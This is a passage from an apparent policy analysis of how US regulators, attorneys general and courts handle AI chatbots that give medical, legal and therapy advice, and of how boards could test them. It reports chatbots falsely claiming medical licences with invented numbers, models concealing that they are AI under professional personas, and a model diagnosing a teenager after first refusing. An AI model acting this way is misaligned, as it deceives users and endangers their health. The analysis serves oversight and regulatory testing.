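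Shapiro's announcement also promoted four proposals for new laws. Three would require age checks and parental consent for companion chatbots, detection of children's mentions of self-harm or violence, and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human. The fourth would ban sexually explicit or violent content featuring children. A medical board could not impose any of these by enforcing its practice act, although some address more serious dangers than a false licence number.

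### Fiction and disclaimers as a defence

Character Technologies contends that its characters are fictional and meant for role-play, and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. In the law firm Dechert's summary of the argument, a user who has been told a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

Reliance would matter a great deal if a patient were suing for damages, but it should matter less here because the board does not have to show an injury. The company has a better argument about the words "purport" and "hold forth", which fit poorly with a character everyone knows is invented.

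King's method gives the company's argument some support, because he entered the site as a character and picked a scene in which he was the patient. The company could say that he asked about a licence inside a story and got an answer that suited the story. The board would reply that he asked about a real state and a real register, and that an ordinary user with depression could have asked the same thing in earnest. The test would have been cleaner if King had then stepped out of the scene, written that he was a real person who needed help, and asked again.

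The company can also point out that a user created Emilie, but its own model produced the licence number. McDermott's lawyers expect that disclaimers alone won't be enough, particularly on a platform that lets anyone create a doctor character. They advise companies, so they have reason to err on the side of caution.

No court appears to have ruled on these arguments or on the preliminary injunction by early December 2026.

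### What the bankruptcy does to the case

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company cited high costs and potential liabilities from litigation. Pennsylvania's suit sought no money, so it probably added little to those liabilities, though the company would have had legal costs in defending it.

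A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits against the company. Federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their police or regulatory power. A state can pursue its case and enforce an injunction, but it cannot collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy process. Pennsylvania's petition fits the exception unusually well because a medical board brought it only to stop ongoing conduct. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy court need not first decide whether a regulator is using its power legitimately, so Character Technologies would struggle to stop the case by accusing the board of protecting doctors.

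The stay restricts other plaintiffs more. A family seeking damages normally has to wait or file its claim in the bankruptcy court. Kentucky's attorney general, who is also suing the company, may be able to have a court set a penalty but would then have to seek payment alongside the other creditors. There seems to be no reported ruling on how the exception applies to either state's suit.

The sale of the platform is a bigger threat to Pennsylvania's case than the stay. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the brand, website, apps and AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney won a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, and certain legal claims, for $20 million. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both deals for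 7 and 8 December, and the company expects them to close around 31 December.

After that, an order against Character Technologies would bind a company that no longer runs the chatbot, so a judge might dismiss the case as moot. Buyers in such sales usually take the assets free of claims against the seller, so Smirks and Pangs would probably not have to answer for what Emilie told King in the spring. But a bankruptcy sale cannot give the buyer permission to break Pennsylvania law. The board could ask the Commonwealth Court to add the new owner to the case. Or it could send an investigator to repeat the conversation in January, then file a new petition. This would be slower but would avoid arguments about whether one company must answer for another.

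### The states' conditions for the sale

On 14 October, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court what they would want from a buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that their list included the removal of characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or lawyers. The list went further than Pennsylvania's petition because it covered three professions and included steps for the buyer to take. The states also wanted better age checks, crisis safeguards, limits on training models with users' chats, and a chance for users to delete their data before a sale.

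Several states had already been investigating the company and had tried to negotiate terms with it, but they had not reached an agreement before the bankruptcy. The attorneys general pointed out that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary, so a buyer could reverse them.

According to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026), the judge indicated on 30 October that he would overrule objections to the bidding rules. The standard contract for bidders, filed on 5 November, contained none of the nine conditions the attorneys general wanted. Under that contract, investigations by attorneys general would also not count as a serious change in the business. The court could still add conditions when it approves the sale.

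The final deal excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* lists 41 states and the District of Columbia as opponents of the data sale, and their pressure may have contributed to the exclusion. The company also said that the buyer would maintain its safety standards, but it did not mention characters that pose as doctors. A state that wants minors' conversations as evidence will have to get them from the bankrupt company, not the new owner.

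### Illinois after the therapy ban

Illinois has had the broader law since August 2025, but IDFPR does not appear to have announced a fine against an AI company in the act's first 16 months. The department's annual report for the year to June 2025 ends before the act took effect, and later reports in the same format would not show how many health complaints concerned chatbots. The department may also have opened investigations or sent warning letters without making them public.

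The state's best-documented investigation of a chatbot company came from the Illinois Attorney General's office. Its press release *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists Illinois among the states that began investigating Character.AI after a lawsuit over a teenager's death in 2024. The release notes that some of the company's characters present themselves as psychologists and therapists, which is close to what the therapy act forbids. But it describes the possible violations as breaches of consumer protection and privacy law, and does not mention IDFPR.

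Slingshot AI, which makes the therapy app Ash, stopped offering it in Illinois in response to the ban. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people who downloaded Ash there saw a message urging them to email their legislators. The message said the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving riskier, unregulated chatbots alone. Another mental health app, Earkick, stayed available, and its maker replaced the words "empathetic AI counselor" in its marketing with a description of a chatbot for self-care.

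Slingshot's withdrawal of Ash from Illinois is evidence of deterrence, because the company gave up customers without being fined. Leaving also cost it fairly little, since Illinois has less than 4 percent of the US population, while per-conversation fines could ruin a start-up. Slingshot had built and promoted Ash for therapy, so it would have found it hard to use the self-help exemption without giving up its main selling point.

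Whether the withdrawal protected anyone depends on what Ash's users did next. Suppose 10,000 people in Illinois had used the app and it seriously harmed one in 1,000 of them each year, or ten people. If 6,000 then switched to a general assistant and the other 4,000 stopped using chatbots for therapy, the ban would reduce the harm from chatbots only if the assistant seriously harmed fewer than one user in 600 each year. If it harmed one in 500, 12 people would be seriously harmed each year instead of ten.

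These numbers are invented, and they leave out the people Ash was helping. Some of its former users may have found a human therapist, which would count in the law's favour, but others may have had nobody to talk to. The withdrawal shows that the law deterred the product and that users lost access to it, but unless the state surveys those users, it's unclear which effect mattered more for patients.

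Companies that make general chatbots do not appear to have changed them specifically for Illinois. In October 2025, OpenAI revised its usage policies to bar customers from using its services for tailored medical or legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. That rule applied everywhere, and the head of OpenAI's health research said that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed. In January 2026, the company introduced ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records, and said it was not meant for diagnosis or treatment. The decision to expand into health at that time suggests that OpenAI did not fear licensing boards.

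So far, the Illinois act has driven out a product marketed as therapy, while people can still discuss their depression with chatbots that aren't. The protection theory of licensing could justify this only if specialised apps were more dangerous than general ones. The result would be strange if Ash's maker had put more work into clinical safety than the makers of general chatbots.

### DoNotPay and untested claims

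State bars had an early chance to act against an AI product when DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In January 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, planned to have a defendant in traffic court repeat arguments that the software sent to an earpiece. Browder cancelled the experiment and said that several state bars had threatened the company, one with the possibility of six months in jail. The threats stopped the courtroom plan, but DoNotPay went on selling legal documents and other services.

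MillerKing, a Chicago law firm competing with DoNotPay, then sued the company for false advertising. A federal judge dismissed the suit in November 2023 because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay had injured it. By contrast, a lawyer can complain to a bar about a rival without proving any loss.

The FTC announced its own case against DoNotPay in September 2024 and made its order final the following February. It alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's and had not retained lawyers to check it. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not claim that its service can substitute for a professional unless it has evidence for the claim.

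The FTC only had to show that customers had paid for a promise DoNotPay couldn't support, so it did not need to decide whether the company had practised law. The order also lets DoNotPay test its product and advertise the results. But if a bar had won a case over unlicensed practice, the company would have had to stop the work even if its documents were excellent.

The order is still modest. It became final about four years after some customers had subscribed, and $193,000 would do little to deter a well-funded company. The FTC's approach would also miss a vendor that promises nothing. If Tarnwell's maker advertised only "a friendly voice", the FTC would have no claim about therapy to test, even if the chatbot provided therapy badly.

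### Attorneys general and injured users

Attorneys general have gone further than boards against the same companies. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Character Technologies and its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. It came more than a year after the 2024 lawsuit over the teenager's death. Kentucky alleges that the company violated state consumer law by exposing minors to harm. Its case could cover the product's design and what the company knew about the risks, while Pennsylvania's concerns only what a character claimed to be. Naming the founders could matter more now, because the company's bankruptcy does not automatically stop a suit against them.

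Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The attorney general alleges that the company promoted ChatGPT in a way that made people believe it could diagnose medical conditions, and that some users made health decisions on that basis. Texas's attorney general began investigating Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI in August 2025 over chatbots presented as mental health tools. Texas had not sued at the time of McDermott's account.

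All three attorneys general were dealing with conduct that a licensing board might consider within its jurisdiction. They used consumer protection law, which lets them argue about advertising and design without defining the practice of medicine. New York's legislators also seem to prefer enforcement by the attorney general. Their bill on chatbots that give professional advice originally let injured users sue. Dechert reports that on 26 May 2026 the state Senate passed an amended version that has the attorney general enforce the law instead, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The bill then went to the Assembly.

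Private plaintiffs have made bolder claims about licensing. The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California after her death in 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing the drug that controlled her seizures. Such a schedule is much harder to dismiss as general information than a list of symptoms, because setting one patient's doses is medicine under almost any definition. Rules about professional titles would not prevent this kind of harm.

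Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes another California suit, in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He says the advice often came with spiritual guidance. He will have to show that he would otherwise have gone to a doctor in time.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The plaintiff in *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation* is a ChatGPT user's legal opponent. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer in January 2024. About a year later she asked her lawyer whether she could reopen it, and he reminded her that she had signed a release. According to the insurer, she then consulted ChatGPT, dismissed the lawyer and used ChatGPT to produce many court filings. Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026, seeking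 $300,000 for the cost of dealing with the filings and $10 million in punitive damages.

Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, explains that Illinois has a 1917 law forbidding corporations to provide legal services, which seems well suited to this case. Oddly, the insurer Nippon Life relied instead on an act from the mid-1800s that bars unlicensed persons from practising law. OpenAI can therefore dispute whether the older act covers a company's software, a question the 1917 law might have avoided.

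In May 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, and the case was still pending when Kalish wrote on 9 October. The judge could dismiss it without deciding whether ChatGPT may give legal advice in Illinois, by finding that the insurer has no right to sue under the act or that Dela Torre was responsible for what she filed. A ruling for Nippon Life would be more informative, but a federal trial judge's reading of Illinois law would not bind the state's courts.

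AI-assisted legal work is already common. Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. AI detectors make mistakes, and a filing written with AI may be better than what the person would have written alone. But if the figure is roughly right, courts see far more AI-assisted legal work than bar offices do.

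The main actions compare as follows. "No ruling reported" refers to early December 2026.

| Who acted | Against whom | Harm alleged | How fast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's medical board and Department of State | Character Technologies | No injury, only a false licence claim to an investigator | Within three months of creating a task force | No ruling reported; platform about to change hands |
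| FTC | DoNotPay | Customers paid for a service that the company had not tested | Order final about two years after the bars' threats | $193,000 and limits on advertising |
| Kentucky's attorney general | Character Technologies and its founders | Harm to minors | More than a year after the 2024 lawsuit over a death | No ruling reported |
| Florida's attorney general | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Users relied on ChatGPT for health decisions | Unclear, because the suit covers many users | No ruling reported |
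| Nippon Life | OpenAI | Cost of answering court filings | About a year after the user turned to ChatGPT | Still pending in October 2026 |
| Parents of a woman with epilepsy | OpenAI | Death after a change in medication | In the year of the death | No ruling reported |

Pennsylvania acted before anyone had reported an injury, as a licensing system is supposed to do. Most of the other cases followed a loss. But private plaintiffs and attorneys general brought the cases alleging the most serious harm, and only the FTC's case has produced a final order.

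### Why boards have not sued the largest companies

No licensing board appears to have taken public action against OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic by early December 2026. A board may have written to one of them privately. The California agency that is considering court action has not named a large AI developer as a target.

Legal risk is probably the main reason for starting with false-credential cases. Pennsylvania could build a case on a false licence number, but if an assistant introduces itself as software and gives medical advice, a board would have to prove that the advice itself counted as practising medicine, then defend that position against a free-speech challenge. If the board lost, every AI vendor in the state could cite the ruling as precedent. A cautious lawyer would want to win a few credential cases first.

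The gap in money between boards and AI companies makes the risk worse. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI earned revenue equal to the annual budget of California's medical board about every 17 hours. An attorney general's office has more experience with large defendants and can share the work with other states, as 40 states did in the Character.AI bankruptcy. Boards in different states could also cooperate, but each would have to prove a violation of its own state's practice act.

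The lack of action is some evidence against the simplest version of the cartel theory. If boards existed mainly to suppress competitors, they should be most interested in the assistants that millions of people already ask about their health and legal problems. But a cartel might avoid a case it expected to lose, especially if the defendant could sue individual board members under antitrust law. Many doctors and lawyers also use these assistants at work and might object to a case that threatened their access.

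The private suits may make it easier for a board to act later. If the epilepsy case survives, the parents' lawyers can demand records that a state investigator would struggle to get, including the conversations about the dosing schedule. Some of that evidence may become public at trial. California's medical board could then use a real patient's record, rather than a role-playing character, to argue that ChatGPT had practised medicine. But the board would have to wait for the litigation, and by then OpenAI would probably have replaced the version the patient used.

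## Testing chatbots for evidence of a violation

A board's staff can gather evidence about a chatbot by opening an account and asking it questions, without waiting for a patient to sue. They can check in minutes whether a licence number it gives is invented, but a case about dangerous advice needs an agreed standard, many conversations and experts who can defend the scoring in court.

### False licence numbers on five sites

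In June 2026, about a month after Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's maker, White, reporting for Spotlight PA, repeated the state's method on ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots found through online articles and message boards. White picked a ready-made doctor character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create one, then listed hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi) claimed to hold a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave a false licence number. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini made no such claim under the same circumstances.

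A board would do better to start with Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" than with Replika's character, because the evidence would be stronger. Talkie already listed Dr. Jenna, which had more than 37,000 "connectors". The character suggested depression, claimed five years of practice and gave the licence number 12345. Replika's character at first said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It produced a licence number only after White told it that it was a doctor, so Replika could argue that the reporter supplied the falsehood.

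Two of the five companies answered White's questions. Replika said it had never offered itself as a medical triage service and had "taken measures" in response to valid concerns in Pennsylvania's lawsuit, but did not describe them. Kindroid said its model makes up a licence number for a doctor character just as it would make up a patient's history, and cannot look anything up in the state's register. That is probably accurate but doesn't help Kindroid much, because a company that can predict a false claim can also filter it out.

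White does not report how many conversations the test took or how often each character repeated its claim. The test therefore shows that these products can produce false licence numbers, but not how often users see them. It also shows that a single reporter can find such claims without special software, and that products making them were still available after one company was sued.

Chatbots acknowledge being AI much less often when they are assigned a professional role. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 models four questions about where their expertise came from. With no assigned role, or as a plain AI assistant, the models acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of answers. The rate fell to 36.2% with a professional role and to 24% with the role of neurosurgeon.

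In a second experiment, Diep added one sentence to the neurosurgeon persona's instructions: "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly." The share of answers that acknowledged being AI rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. A board negotiating a settlement should therefore ask for specific wording and then test the result, since a third of the answers still did not acknowledge being AI. Diep's questions did not mention licences, so chatbots could give false licence numbers at quite different rates.

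### Whether a chatbot practises law

If a chatbot claims no credentials, a board needs a standard for separating work reserved for licensed professionals from general information. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) took their standard from 65 court rulings on unlicensed help with immigration, bankruptcy, injuries, foreclosure and family matters. They rewrote each ruling as a story told by someone with the same problem.

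One ruling concerned a company that charged an Ohio couple $995 and drafted a court document for their foreclosure case. In the test, a user who is behind on the mortgage asks which documents to file, then for help writing them, then which legal authorities to cite. The scoring guide follows the court's reasoning, so a chatbot passes if it explains how foreclosure generally works, but naming the documents this user should file counts as practising law.

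The researchers gave each case to 23 models six times, including the user's state in the prompt three times and omitting it three times. Another AI model classed 58.4% of the 26,910 answers as unlicensed practice. The rate ranged from 20.3% for one of Meta's models to 88.5% for one of DeepSeek's. Claude Fable 5's rate was 35.6 percentage points higher than that of Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out before Anthropic removed legal advice from the hazards in its published principles. The two models differ in other ways, so the policy change may not explain the whole gap.

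At these rates, a bar office could find examples in an afternoon. But the scoring guide is strict. For the Ohio case, it counts any template for a court document as practising law. Escher and colleagues also accept that courts may not treat software as they treated the people in the original cases. The automated scoring was only moderately reliable: its agreement with each of two human scorers was about 0.6, compared with 0.78 between the two humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A bar could avoid that problem by choosing cases from its own state and having a lawyer score the answers.

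Four lawyers each read ten conversations to judge the quality of the chatbots' answers, which is a separate question from whether the chatbots practised law without a licence. They complained that the chatbots didn't ask for essential facts, such as whether someone in a car accident had symptoms of a brain injury. One model's answer included a threat to complain to an insurer's regulator, which the reviewing lawyer thought might count as extortion. The lawyers may have been biased, because they knew the answers came from chatbots and their profession has a stake in the result. Forty conversations are also too few to give an error rate, but another lawyer could easily check a specific fault such as the threat.

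### Whether medical advice is safe

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test a medical board could present with most confidence. They wrote a reference standard for each of 150 questions about breathing problems before they collected any answers. In July 2026 they asked three chatbots each question twice through the companies' ordinary websites. Two respiratory physicians scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, and a third settled some of their disagreements.

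| Chatbot | Clinically acceptable | Major safety error | Too little urgency in high-risk cases | Clinically consistent when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 3.3% | 8% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 6.0% | 16% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74.0% | 10.0% | 22% | 84.7% |

A third of the questions described emergencies, a far larger share than ordinary users would ask about, so these are not the error rates in everyday use. A board could show that ChatGPT made a major safety error on five of the 150 questions, but not that a competent doctor would have made fewer, because no doctors answered the same questions.

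The choice of questions can greatly change the result. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's consumer health product recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly but sent people with a dangerous complication of diabetes, or with failing lungs, for an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The tests covered different products, which could also explain the gap between 8% and 52%. But a company accused based on one test will look for another on which its product does better. A board should fix its questions and scoring rules before testing, as Xiao and colleagues did, so that the company can't accuse it of choosing only the questions that the chatbot got wrong.

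### Whether a chatbot acts as a therapist

Mental health is harder to test because problems may not appear until late in a conversation. For *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers. One AI model played the teenager, and another scored the chatbot's replies against 22 safety criteria. Across 18 chatbots and 32,555 conversations, the failure rate was 43.3%. It fell to 24.9% when the researchers told the chatbots that the user was a teenager and instructed them to put safety first.

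Some of the criteria are close to what a psychology board would enforce. Even with the extra instructions, the chatbots broke the rule against diagnosing mental health conditions in 60% of the cases where it applied. Without those instructions, the failure rate rose by 11.8 percentage points when the teenager pushed back after a refusal. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 told a 16-year-old with nightmares that it could not diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder, then said after repeated requests that the teenager probably had it. An investigator who stopped at the first refusal would have missed this.

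The headline rates overstate how often a single conversation goes wrong, because the researchers ran several versions of each scenario and counted a failure if the chatbot failed any version. They also connected directly to the companies' models, as Escher and colleagues did for the commercial chatbots, so the results leave out any extra safeguards in the apps that teenagers use. A board should test the app itself, because that is what the company offers to the public.

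Clinicians often disagree about what counts as a failure. When three of them scored the same conversations for Mock and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, collected 488 ratings from 27 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same exchange. A board that must meet a "clear and convincing" standard would struggle if the company could find a respectable psychologist who thought the reply was fine. The board would be safer building its case on replies that nearly every clinician would condemn, such as help with hiding a suicide attempt.

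### How often models warn users

Companies often rely on disclaimers, but their models now rarely give them. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked each model 500 medical questions three times. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the one 2022 model they tested to 0.97% for models released in 2025. The 2022 model included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers to mental health questions.

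The researchers counted only explicit statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, so "see your doctor" did not count. Models have mostly stopped making such statements, but many still refer people to a professional. Reis (2026) found that between 74% and 89% of answers from four models referred the user to medical care explicitly or urgently. In Escher and colleagues' legal test, 81% of answers suggested a lawyer or other outside help, although the rate was 38.8% for the OpenAI model labelled "chat-latest".

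A missing disclaimer would rarely prove a violation, because practice acts don't generally require one, but it would weaken the company's argument that users knew they were not getting professional advice. A notice in the terms of service is a poor substitute. The physician Jennifer Kraschnewski told White that she doubted such warnings get through to users at all.

### Why a product is harder to pin down than a person

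One reliable witness may be enough to prove that a person lied about having a licence, but when a chatbot falsely claims to have one, the company can reply that the answer was a rare accident. The chatbots in Xiao and colleagues' test gave clinically inconsistent answers to between 6% and 15% of repeated questions. A company's lawyer could therefore repeat the investigator's question in front of a judge and get a harmless answer, even if the original transcript was genuine.

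The product may also have changed in the meantime. Xiao and colleagues left five days between their two rounds of questions and could check only the model name on the screen, so they could not tell how much of the inconsistency came from chance and how much from unseen changes to the product. Buying access to a version of the model fixed at a particular date does not solve the problem, because the company's current safety systems may still affect its answers, as Escher and colleagues point out. An investigator should record the whole session, with the date, the account settings and the version shown, because the same test may be impossible to repeat later.

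A chatbot's answers also depend on what users tell it. When users named their state, 21 of the 23 models tested by Escher and colleagues became more likely to give legal advice. Real users also leave out facts that a test question would include. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* describes a trial in which people used one of three older chatbots to identify a hypothetical patient's problem. They succeeded about a third of the time, no better than a control group using ordinary search engines. The researchers partly blamed users for not giving the chatbots all the relevant information, but that is a weak excuse for a product that acts like a professional, since part of a doctor's job is finding out what a patient has left out.

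The company also holds the best evidence. It could search its records for every conversation in which a chatbot gave a licence number and report an exact count, while an outsider can only estimate. A board could ask for that search in a settlement without receiving any private transcripts, though it would need a way to check that the company had done it honestly. Judging the quality of advice this way would be much harder, because no simple search can find every dangerous reply.

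### How many conversations a board needs

Suppose Tarnwell encourages a suicidal user to keep it secret in one out of every 1,000 conversations about suicide. How many test conversations would a board need to see this happen? If the fault has probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The board has a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once when that product falls to 5%:

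(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

| How often the fault occurs | Test conversations needed | Faults in a million real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |

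Tarnwell's fault would appear in one of every 1,000 conversations, so a board would need about 3,000 to find it. A fault this rare would still affect 1,000 people in every million such conversations.

Pennsylvania's petition quotes one investigator's conversation with the chatbot "Emilie". One conversation is enough if the state only has to show that the company broke the law once. If it was the first try, it also suggests that Emilie's false claims were common, because a fault in fewer than 5% of such conversations would have less than a 5% chance of appearing on the first try. But McDermott describes the conversation as one of several that investigators started on the site. If they had tried 50 characters and quoted the worst, the transcript would be much weaker evidence of how often users encounter a chatbot posing as a psychiatrist. Investigators should therefore also record the conversations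 in which nothing went wrong.

A board can use the same formula to check a repair. If Tarnwell's maker claims to have fixed the fault and the board finds no examples in 3,000 new conversations, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is now below one in 1,000. The result applies only to the kinds of conversation the board tested. Sending the same message 3,000 times would reveal little about how Tarnwell responds to users who phrase things differently, which is why Mock and colleagues varied each scenario.

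### What testing would cost

No board could reasonably do all this by hand. Escher and colleagues estimated that scoring their 26,910 answers manually would take almost 31 weeks of full-time work, or nearly three minutes per answer. At that rate, one person would need about ten weeks to score 3,000 conversations with three answers each, not counting the time to hold the conversations.

Automation makes the conversations cheap. AI companies charge by the token, or word fragment. If the chatbot, the simulated user and the automated scorer together process 100,000 tokens per conversation, at an average price of $5 per million, the 3,000 conversations would cost $1,500. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran their simulations with free, open-source testing software, which a board could also use.

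Checking the results would cost more. If the fault occurs once in 1,000 conversations, 3,000 conversations should contain about three examples. A scorer that wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations would add about 150 false alarms. A psychologist who spent ten minutes on each flagged conversation would need about 25 hours, which would cost $5,000 at $200 an hour. The scorer will also miss some real faults. If it misses a quarter of them, the board needs 4,000 conversations to keep its 95% chance of finding one.

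A technical specialist might need two months to set up the first test, at perhaps $20,000. On these assumptions, the whole test would cost under $30,000, less than three maximum fines under Illinois's therapy act. Many boards could afford that, though few have anyone who could run the test. The estimate also excludes the cost of defending the results against the company's experts. If Tarnwell has only a phone app that outside software can't connect to, the specialist would also have to automate the app or pay people to type the messages. Repeating the test on a new version would cost about $6,500, because the board would already have the scenarios and software.

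## Official programmes that permit AI services in licensed fields

A government can require a company to disclose what it knows about its chatbot's failures in return for permission to operate, whereas a board that tests the chatbot from outside has to guess. Utah has let an AI system renew prescriptions and has separately opened its legal market to new kinds of provider. Colorado's legal regulator has said it will ordinarily take no action against some legal tools, and England has authorised a law firm built around AI.

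### Doctronic's agreement with Utah

On 6 January 2026, Utah announced that AI from Doctronic, a company that offers a free AI health assistant and $39 video visits with doctors, could renew prescriptions for Utah patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the programme the first state-approved one of its kind in the country. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the document is titled a draft, the office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic had all signed it in October 2025.

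A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. The programme covers about 190 medicines, including common drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances. The AI may not start a treatment or change a dose.

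Human review decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks it afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Reviews on this scale can miss rare errors. If the AI wrongly approved one dangerous renewal in every 1,000, and each patient made one request, the first phase would have only a 22 percent chance of including such a case, and the first two phases together a 71 percent chance.

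In return for these safeguards, the licensing division agreed not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the terms. Patients can still sue, and other agencies can still enforce their own laws. But the division also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, if the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells patients that licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement. A doctor's name on the prescription protects patients less if the state has promised not to act against that doctor's licence.

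In exchange, Doctronic must report to the state every month how many requests its AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and what users complained about. It must also supply a random sample of redacted cases and report any harm it learns of. The office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. Pennsylvania's investigator had neither this information nor this power when he opened an account on Character.AI.

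### The medical board's letter and the state's refusal

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the programme's immediate suspension in a letter dated 20 April. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, eight of them doctors and three physician assistants. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one could stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. They did not mention any patient whom Doctronic had harmed.

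The members also objected that nobody had consulted them before the launch. Alan Smith, the board's chair, said that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news. Speaking for himself, he told the Associated Press that the state had in effect told them they had no say (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions*, 2026). Under the agreement, the board's only role was to receive the performance results.

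The state refused the next day. The heads of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They described the board as advisory and invited it to look at the data and help assess future proposals. In a footnote, they complained that the board members had acted outside a public meeting, contrary to the intent of the state's open-meetings law.

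Suspending the pilot would have been a poor remedy at that point. A doctor was checking each renewal in advance, so suspension would have prevented little harm, and it would have kept the state from learning how often the AI was wrong. The board would have had a stronger case for demanding a veto over the move to phase two, when that check disappears. But its complaint about consultation was fair, because the state had asked individual clinicians for advice and left out the board, which advises it on disciplining prescribers.

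### The best case for each side

Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, argue that "the status quo is the biggest risk". They cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, including its cost. Utah has about 1 percent of the US population, so on these figures it would have roughly 375 deaths a year from such difficulties. Faster renewals could prevent only some of them, since Doctronic doesn't make the drugs cheaper. Preventing even a small share would matter, but the pilot has not yet shown that its users take their medicines more reliably.

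The state's best argument is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board implied in its letter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy pointed out in its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) that covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Most states, including Utah, also let pharmacists give an emergency refill based on the dispensing record. By one estimate, 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so the alternative to Doctronic may be no refill.

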